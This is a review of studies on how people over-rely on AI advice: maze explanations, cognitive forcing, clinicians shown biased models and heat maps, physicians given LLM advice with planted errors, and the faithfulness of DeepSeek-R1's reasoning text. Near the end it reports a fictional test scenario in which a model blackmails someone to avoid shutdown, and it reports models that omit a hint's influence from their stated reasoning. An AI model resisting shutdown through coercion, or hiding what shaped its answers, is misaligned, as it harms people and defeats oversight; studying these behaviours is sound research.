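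In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a recommended exit and earning fewer credits for one with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which people valued the two equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These differences are good evidence that people noticed how much effort an explanation saved them.

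Before the maze experiments, the team began two similar ones with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped early because they saw no large effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the highlights saved people little work because even five paragraphs were easy to skim, and many participants did report skimming. This interpretation fits their account, but they came up with it after seeing the results and then chose a task that suited the account better. The maze results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they give little idea of how often this happens in ordinary work.

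### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let the person verify the adviser's answer. They compare such explanations to the certificates that computer scientists use for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check one by looking at each link once.

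To support the claim, they classified 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the advice, and there was no complementary performance. In five, including the mazes, the explanation made verification possible and complementary performance followed. In the other three, which included Bansal and colleagues' review and LSAT tasks, people outperformed the adviser both with and without explanations.

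Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes their claim hard to refute, because whenever an explanation helped, one could say it had made verification a little easier. The maze experiments are a stronger test because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took.

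Many of the tasks that researchers study offer no easy way to check an explanation. A list of influential factors such as age cannot show whether a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An AI adviser might call a film review positive and highlight its genuine praise for the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. To discover the mistake, the reader would have to read the whole review and so do the original task themselves.

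A small change to a maze task can also make the AI's answer hard to check quickly. Suppose the question is which of three exits is closest to the start. A valid path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem, though people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. They did not test this, but the LSAT explanations that helped people in Cohen and colleagues' study also covered every option.

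People who cannot verify an answer may still notice that the adviser had a bad reason for it. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. But the diagnosis could still be correct, so the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch. Fok and Weld also think such obvious flaws are rare, because advisers often make mistakes for reasons that look credible.

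Verifiability may not be enough on its own, either. Fok and Weld's example of easy verification is a factual question with a highlighted passage from a trusted source, but the abandoned Wikipedia experiments used almost exactly that arrangement. Fok and Weld's claim seems to also need the cost-benefit account, because checking has to take little effort compared with doing the task, and the Wikipedia questions were already easy.

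### Reading Java with an AI assistant

To weigh effort, people need some sense of how hard they are working. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found signs that this sense can be unreliable. They asked 20 computer science students to read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines each. For three programs, students could consult the chatbot Gemini on a second screen. After each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still visible but without the chatbot.

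White and colleagues measured cognitive load by attaching a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. The motor vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student responded by pressing a button worn on the thumb. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. Researchers often use this method to study distracted drivers. It suits reading because students can feel a vibration without looking away from the text. It also measures load during the task, whereas a questionnaire relies on memory. The researchers excluded the moments when students were typing questions to Gemini, because typing can interfere with pressing the button.

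Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI assistance, which would be a delay of about 56 milliseconds for someone who normally took half a second. The slowdown was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, which they took without Gemini. Yet their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = .18), and they scored an average of 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. The first half of the paper's title slightly overstates the result, since students did not rate the assisted tasks as easier.

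White and colleagues think using the chatbot was a second task on top of reading the code, because students had to write questions, compare the replies with the program and decide whether to trust them. The researchers take the slower quiz responses as a sign that some students had relied on Gemini instead of building their own mental model of the program, and then had to make up for it. About a quarter of the students described letting the AI's explanations replace their own reading. One complained of having "missed a lot of vital information" while reading the chatbot's long replies.

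A higher load can also mean that people are thinking more deeply, as White and colleagues acknowledge, and the quiz was too easy to show whether they were. The experiment had no condition in which students read notes by a person on the second screen, so some of the slowdown might come from having two texts to compare, whoever or whatever wrote the second one.

Twenty students is a small sample, but each worked both with and without AI, which removes much of the variation between people, and together they provided 8,048 usable responses. White and colleagues calculated that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of 5.9%. However, their statistical model allowed for some students being slower in general, though apparently not for AI slowing some students more than others. The result may therefore be less certain than the reported p-value (below .001) suggests.

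The study's findings of no difference are much weaker evidence. Each student rated their workload only six times, so the researchers could have missed a modest change. Students earned a perfect quiz score on 50% of the tasks with AI and 58% of those without, which left little room for AI to improve their understanding. White and colleagues also found no sign that experience with Java changed the slowdown, but only one student had less than a year of experience and only three had five years or more. Half the students had rarely or never used a language model, so professional programmers who use AI every day, often inside their editing software, might find it less distracting.

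If people do underestimate the effort of working with an AI, they will sometimes choose badly between accepting its answer, checking it and solving the problem themselves. The maze participants noticed that written directions were tiresome, but the difference was obvious and the researchers had asked them to put a price on it. The extra work of moving between a program and a chatbot may be harder to notice.

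### Making people think first

Designers can also try cognitive forcing, whether or not checking is easy. It interrupts quick judgements so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes largely from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses called "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. One forcing design hid the suggestion until people clicked a button, another made them decide before seeing it and then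 let them change their answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, other designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately or offered no AI help.

The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates when the AI had got it wrong.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong answer | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
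| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did far better on these meals without the AI. Forcing also did not improve their results across all the meals. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations. With forcing, people became more sceptical of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. With p = 0.75, the joint-accuracy formula implies that the agreement rate fell from about 72% to 67% while error recovery rose from 8% to 27%.

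Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it harder to simply accept advice. This fits the design in which people decided first, because they had already made the effort of answering before they saw the suggestion. It fits the 30-second wait less well, because a wait delays accepting and checking equally and so should help only if people use the time to think. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their results do not show whether forcing works by making acceptance harder or by giving people time to think.

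Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. But the dislike was mild on average. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants rated the forcing designs 3.62 and the immediate explanations 3.78, a difference that was not significant.

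The dislike was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. They rated the forcing designs 3.44 and the immediate explanations 3.75. Yet they also benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of cases in which they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. If people could switch forcing off, those who benefit most from it might be the first to do so.

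It is less clear whether forcing helps people review longer AI output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on execution plans, which list the steps an AI proposes to take to fulfil a request. They had 214 people review plans and finished drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed. A third group did both, while a control group just clicked "Proceed".

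People who answered the assumption questions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered the what-if questions the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this comparison does not support a claim that strong.

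The second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite results. People given the assumption questions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly (an odds ratio of 0.45), and the tasks with planted errors, which had been harder in the simple comparison, came out as easier. A coding mistake is possible, because both results would reverse if one of the analyses had counted wrong judgements as right.

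The timing may also have weakened the effect. Participants answered the forcing questions after reading the draft and rating how ready it was, so they had already formed an opinion of the AI's work. In the meal experiment, by contrast, one design made people commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's.

Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in reported cognitive load between the groups. Given the Java results, participants may still have made extra effort without noticing it. Participants also considered the what-if questions more helpful, even though the group that answered them had accepted the largest number of flawed plans.

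## Hospital diagnosis: explanations that did not expose a faulty model

In Fok and Weld's example, a doctor grows suspicious when a program diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Regulators have hoped that clinicians would be similarly vigilant. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at that university published a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether clinicians would notice when a model plainly relied on irrelevant information.

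### Models trained to be wrong

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. For every patient, they judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. A patient could have more than one of these diseases.

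Clinicians judged the first two patients on their own. For the next six, they also saw a model's rating for each disease, as Miliard describes in *JAMA research*. The ratings came from a standard model for three of these patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. For the ninth patient, clinicians received advice from an imaginary colleague.

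The study randomly assigned clinicians to see either the ratings alone (231 people) or the ratings with a heat map (226 people), which colours the parts of the X-ray that most affected the rating. For the age-biased model, the map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The figures below are calculated from the changes that The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, gives relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%.

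| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and 9.1 points with one. Most of the loss without heat maps was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly cleared. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had expected participants to notice the misplaced highlights and disregard the ratings.

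Accuracy was slightly higher with the heat maps in both rows, unlike in Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where explanations helped when the adviser was right and hurt when it was wrong. But the heat maps recovered very little of the accuracy lost to the biased models. The study was an online survey, its participants were younger than average, and each saw a biased model's ratings for only three patients, so they had little chance to spot a pattern.

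Radiologists are also vulnerable to wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but they gave the radiologists a misleading impression of the system, since 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

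### How a heat map is made

A neural network that reads X-rays applies layer after layer of learned filters to the picture. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, perhaps 7 by 7 squares each. Every grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture, and the network combines the grids into a score for, say, pneumonia. The most common way of making a heat map, called Grad-CAM, works back from that score:

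1. For every square in every grid, calculate how much the pneumonia score would change if the value in that square rose slightly.
2. Average these figures across each grid. The result is a weight, α, for that grid's pattern.
3. For each position in the picture, multiply the strength of every pattern there, A, by the pattern's weight, and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

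In symbols, the heat H at a given position is

H = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose there are only two patterns, with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. Over the lower left lung their strengths are 5 and 1, so the heat is 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8 and the area glows. Over the collarbone their strengths are 1 and 4, so the total is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, which becomes zero, and the area stays dark.

The map shows only roughly where the evidence for the score lay, because each square of its 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the X-ray. It cannot show why a region counted, because the third step adds all the patterns together, and any of them could have produced a total of 2.8. Showing the patterns separately would not help much, since they have no medical names.

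Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. When a map highlights the collarbone, a clinician therefore can't be sure whether the model relied on bone or the map is inaccurate.

### Reading a reason into the picture

Suppose a map highlights the lower left lung, and the physician looks there and sees a white patch typical of pneumonia. She will probably conclude that the model found the patch. She has supplied this reason herself, and because it is a good one, she has no cause to question it. But the model may have responded to the edge of a tube lying across the same area, or to a texture that no radiologist has a word for. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) defend explanations in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, but they concede that when a map highlights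 a kidney, we do not know that the model recognised a kidney.

Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. A clinician might also justify a map that highlights bone by reasoning that thin bones suggest frailty and that frail people often catch pneumonia. That is sensible medicine, but it is not evidence that this patient has pneumonia. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians can make this kind of mistake by taking a correlation in the model for a cause. MYCIN's printed rules at least named a medical condition that a physician could dispute.

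### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanations of this sort give false reassurance about individual decisions. They would prioritise validation, meaning thorough tests of a model on patients whose diagnoses are known, including patients from other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help in studying a model's general behaviour, but they object to using them at the bedside, where a clinician has only intuition to judge whether an explanation makes sense.

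Ghassemi had made part of this case in a talk the year before, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. In her research, medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions just as much. She also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they could not. In her view, doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on data from a different population.

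Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals do not have to choose between explanations and trials. Trials are slow and expensive, often leave out the kinds of patients doctors actually treat, and can go out of date. Explanations help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also think the objection to explanations applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Entries in a health record are meaningful on their own, so a clinician who learns that a prediction rested on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that is reasonable.

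*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that predicted deaths from patients' records and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The prediction may well have been accurate, but it would fail if the hospital changed its visiting arrangements, and ordinary validation on old records could easily have missed that. The people who found the problem were examining the model as a whole, which Ghassemi also recommends. The remaining dispute is about what to show a clinician who has only a few minutes to consider one patient.

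The best trial in favour of showing heat maps is in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In it, 113 US radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Everyone saw a model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and clear images judged correctly, was 79.1% without the maps and 83.8% with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased images, so the whole gain came from clear ones, where the share judged correctly must have risen from 67.8% to 77.2%.

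In terms of the joint-accuracy formula, the agreement rate rose from 72.4% to 82.1% with heat maps, while error recovery fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. If those rates held for other models, heat maps would improve joint accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 42% of the time. Most models a hospital would buy are right far more often than that overall, but a biased model can be right much less often for the patients its bias affects, such as people over 80 who do not have pneumonia. The trial is therefore compatible with Jabbour's result and gives no reason to expect heat maps to expose a faulty model.

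In a second experiment, heat maps did help workers at a Siemens factory catch the model's mistakes when looking for defects in electronic products. Workers with maps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. They also had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could compare the highlighted component with the same component in that picture. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without the disease, which makes a highlighted area much harder to check.

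Heat maps do not reliably help doctors read medical images, even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

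### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't spot a model's mistakes, a designer might try withholding the wrong predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. Some clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the researchers withheld the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had marked a prediction to be withheld.

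| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it. They had all ticked a box beforehand to confirm that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, but ticking a box is weak evidence of understanding in Clark and Brennan's sense.

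Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the researchers did not test this difference. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, an advantage no hospital would have.

### Language models with planted errors

Language models give physicians advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. People at first worried that physicians would ignore this advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

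*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested the opposite danger, that physicians would follow faulty AI advice. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

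Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the altered ones by about 28 points. Scores fell even though the physicians had been trained and were free to ignore the advice. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The trial also did not vary the written reasons, so their effect can't be separated from that of the wrong diagnosis.

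Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

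The light gives no reasons but shows physicians where to look harder, which is close to what Ghassemi asked for. But the test may overstate how well it works, because the researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text might make the same one, and the light would be green.

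### Step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the explanations and kept the errors the model made on its own. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

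Step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. The diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's figures support that claim only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed its advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the diagnosis and hardly any explanation, and 80.0% with the list, taking the list's first suggestion as GPT-4's diagnosis. The step-by-step reasoning therefore made radiologists no better at rejecting bad advice than the diagnosis with hardly any explanation.

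The three forms of advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis, and in 13 when it listed possible diagnoses, counting only the first. The one extra correct case could account for part of the 7.2-point gap between the reasoning and the bare diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant effect in the cases where the three forms were all right or all wrong.

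The list's poor result is surprising because comments on every option helped in Cohen and colleagues' law-exam study. Those readers chose from four fixed options, one of which was correct, whereas the radiologists had to name a diagnosis themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) gives more direct evidence on whether a model's reasoning exposes its mistakes. When a model's answer was biased, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw it, and showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect. The estimates of the effect's size are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for one odds ratio running from about 6 to nearly 6,000.

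Specialists do catch some errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. One response mentioned a heart abnormality that the scan report did not explicitly state. When the cardiologists asked about a fabrication, AMIE corrected itself, which a heat map cannot do. But they could only ask about fabrications they had noticed, and the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

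## DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning: what readers take from it

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote its step-by-step reasoning for radiologists to read. A reasoning model also writes a long text before it answers, but mainly because this makes the answer more likely to be right. Leading companies usually show people only a summary of that text, so researchers who study how people read it often use DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is one of the few models that show the whole text, according to *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025).

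### Why the model writes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Everything it has written becomes input for the next token, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how its engineers trained a first version called R1-Zero. The model attempted each question 16 times, and a program scored every attempt. It gave points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Nothing in the score depended on the content of the reasoning. The training method then compared each attempt with the other 15:

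advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts use the markers properly, and four reach the right answer and each earn one point for it. Every attempt gets the same points for markers, so those cancel out. The average answer score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, so a pointless aside in a right attempt gets as much credit as the calculation that solved the problem.

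R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew longer. The responses were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek made some effort to fix this in R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that training began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, including text from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. However, when the engineers later trained R1 to be helpful, they judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

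Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that if training rewards only right answers, the reasoning text can move any distance from human language without losing reward, while training on written examples limits how far it can move. They trained three small models on school mathematics and tested how easy the reasoning was to follow by having other small models guess the final answer from part of the text. For two models, rewarding right answers made the text harder to follow than training on examples did. The third could already solve many of the problems, and its text stayed about as easy to follow.

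Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this drift always limits the reward a model can reach. However, their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that became almost certain of the right answers would count as drifting even if it reasoned in perfect English. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. The proof therefore does not establish that readable reasoning must reduce performance. The small loss that DeepSeek measured is more direct evidence that it can.

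### Does the answer depend on the text?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning text as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the text. Models differ widely by that standard. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often the steps in a model's reasoning were necessary for its answer. Fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in most general-purpose models, compared with 74% to 88% in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on five of six tasks.

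Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning can omit something that influenced both. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller model derived from R1 on multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured option B. For each of 40 questions, the researchers picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, copied in the opening sentences of that response, and let the model continue. The model still gave the hinted answer more often when they copied more sentences.

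The hint's influence usually built up over many sentences, so a reader looking for one bad step would probably not find one. The hint affected a series of small choices, including whether to go back and check, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in responses with a hint.

### Which sentence mattered?

Readers can also misunderstand text that does contribute to the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. Someone who can't will have trouble working out how the model got from the question to the answer.

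Levy and colleagues first had to establish which sentences influenced which. To find out whether sentence 4 influenced sentence 7, for example, they deleted sentence 4, kept the question and all the other sentences, and had the model write sentence 7 again. The model always chose its most likely next token, so only the deletion could change the result. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new versions were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as influence and 8 or more as no influence, and left out anything in between. They could not test the sentence just before the one being rewritten, because the model would have written the deleted sentence again.

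In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another seems the natural choice because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres. When the researchers deleted the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

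Eighty people answered 50 questions like this about text from R1 and another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the half who scored higher earned a bonus. Each question had exactly one correct option and showed how the target sentence would begin without that option. The mathematics was at primary-school level, so it was not what made the questions difficult.

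On average, participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither education nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time.

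Participants answered 37.8% of the questions about R1 correctly, compared with 20.9% of those about Qwen3, so R1's text was easier to follow than the overall average suggests. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that people weren't guessing at random. A consistent but mistaken idea of how the sentences connected seems to have led them away from the right option.

### Steps stated twice

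In the sprint example, the researchers deleted a sentence giving the length of a sprint, but the model could still read the length in the question. The deletion therefore cannot show that the model answered without using that fact.

This probably explains a good part of the result. Levy and colleagues print four questions on which at least half the participants agreed on a wrong option, and in three of them the content of that option also appeared elsewhere. For instance, in a problem about sheep, the popular choice was the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model repeated this just before the target sentence, so deleting the first copy changed nothing.

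Participants could have noticed such copies, because the instructions told them that all the other steps would stay in place. But the instructions also asked for the step "crucial" to the target, and a reader could reasonably call a fact crucial even if it appeared twice.

Repetition can't explain every result, though. In the sheep problem, the right option was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Deleting that sentence changed the target, even though the question and an earlier sentence stated the same fact. In another problem, most participants thought that "Wait, 100% increase is doubling" depended on an earlier sentence making the same point. The model wrote it even without that sentence, presumably because it had learned the fact in training. To answer correctly, participants had to predict what the model would have written without a given sentence, which is not quite the same as following its argument.

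Macar and colleagues developed a test that accounts for repetition. After removing a sentence, they had the model continue many times and removed the same content whenever it came back. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. When they removed sentences only once, all kinds seemed about equally important. When they kept the content out for good, sentences that set out a plan had more influence than the rest, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none. This supports the objection that single deletions can mislead. But the importance of planning also fits the sprint example, where the influential sentence was about how to proceed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found a similar pattern in two small models derived from R1, with planning and expressions of uncertainty mattering more than calculations and recalled facts.

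In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step instead of deleting steps. They had it finish the problem 50 times from that point and measured the share of attempts that reached its original answer. They treated a step as important if that share jumped after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking sentences about a possible error. The share did not change after the first, which said the model might have made an error in the problem setup, but it rose from about 52% to 94% after the second, which said the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

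In the smallest model Du and colleagues tested, only about 2% of steps made a clear difference. Language models did poorly at picking out those steps from the text, and even models trained to do this did much worse on correct solutions than on incorrect ones. Du and colleagues did not test people. They also point out that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero, because a capable model would have written it eventually.

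Together, these studies support Levy and colleagues' general claim that readers cannot see from the text which steps mattered. They give less support to the figure of 29% as a measure of how well people understand the text. There is also no human comparison, because nobody can delete a sentence from a person's thoughts and have them think the rest again. If Marta's software wrote text like R1's, a remark such as "let me look at pressure first" might have contributed more to Harbour Road's top ranking than any reading mentioned afterwards, but she would probably have studied the readings.

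### Good for training, tiring to read

R1's text is also useful for training other models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared its value as training data with how people experienced reading it. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each training set paired correct answers with one of four kinds of text: R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation that another model wrote afterwards, or a short account in which a program picked out the relevant facts. Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B.

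A hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then each rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5. The paper calls the results medians, but figures like 3.46 must be averages.

| Text | "I understood the reasoning" | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Later explanation | 4.27 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's account | 4.56 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

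R1's reasoning was the hardest to read. People found the program's account clearest on most questions, but it was among the worst material for training models. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text to improve models and write separate explanations for people. They note that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models already do roughly this by producing a summary for the user as well as the reasoning.

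People rated R1's text as tiring, but nobody tested whether they understood it. Even the R1 group's average rating was above the middle of the scale. One set of questions, labelled "faithfulness", asked whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the passage. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the answers measure only plausibility, which is how convincing the reasoning seems to people. The summaries might therefore have given people a clearer view of an incomplete account.

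### Giving the text chapters

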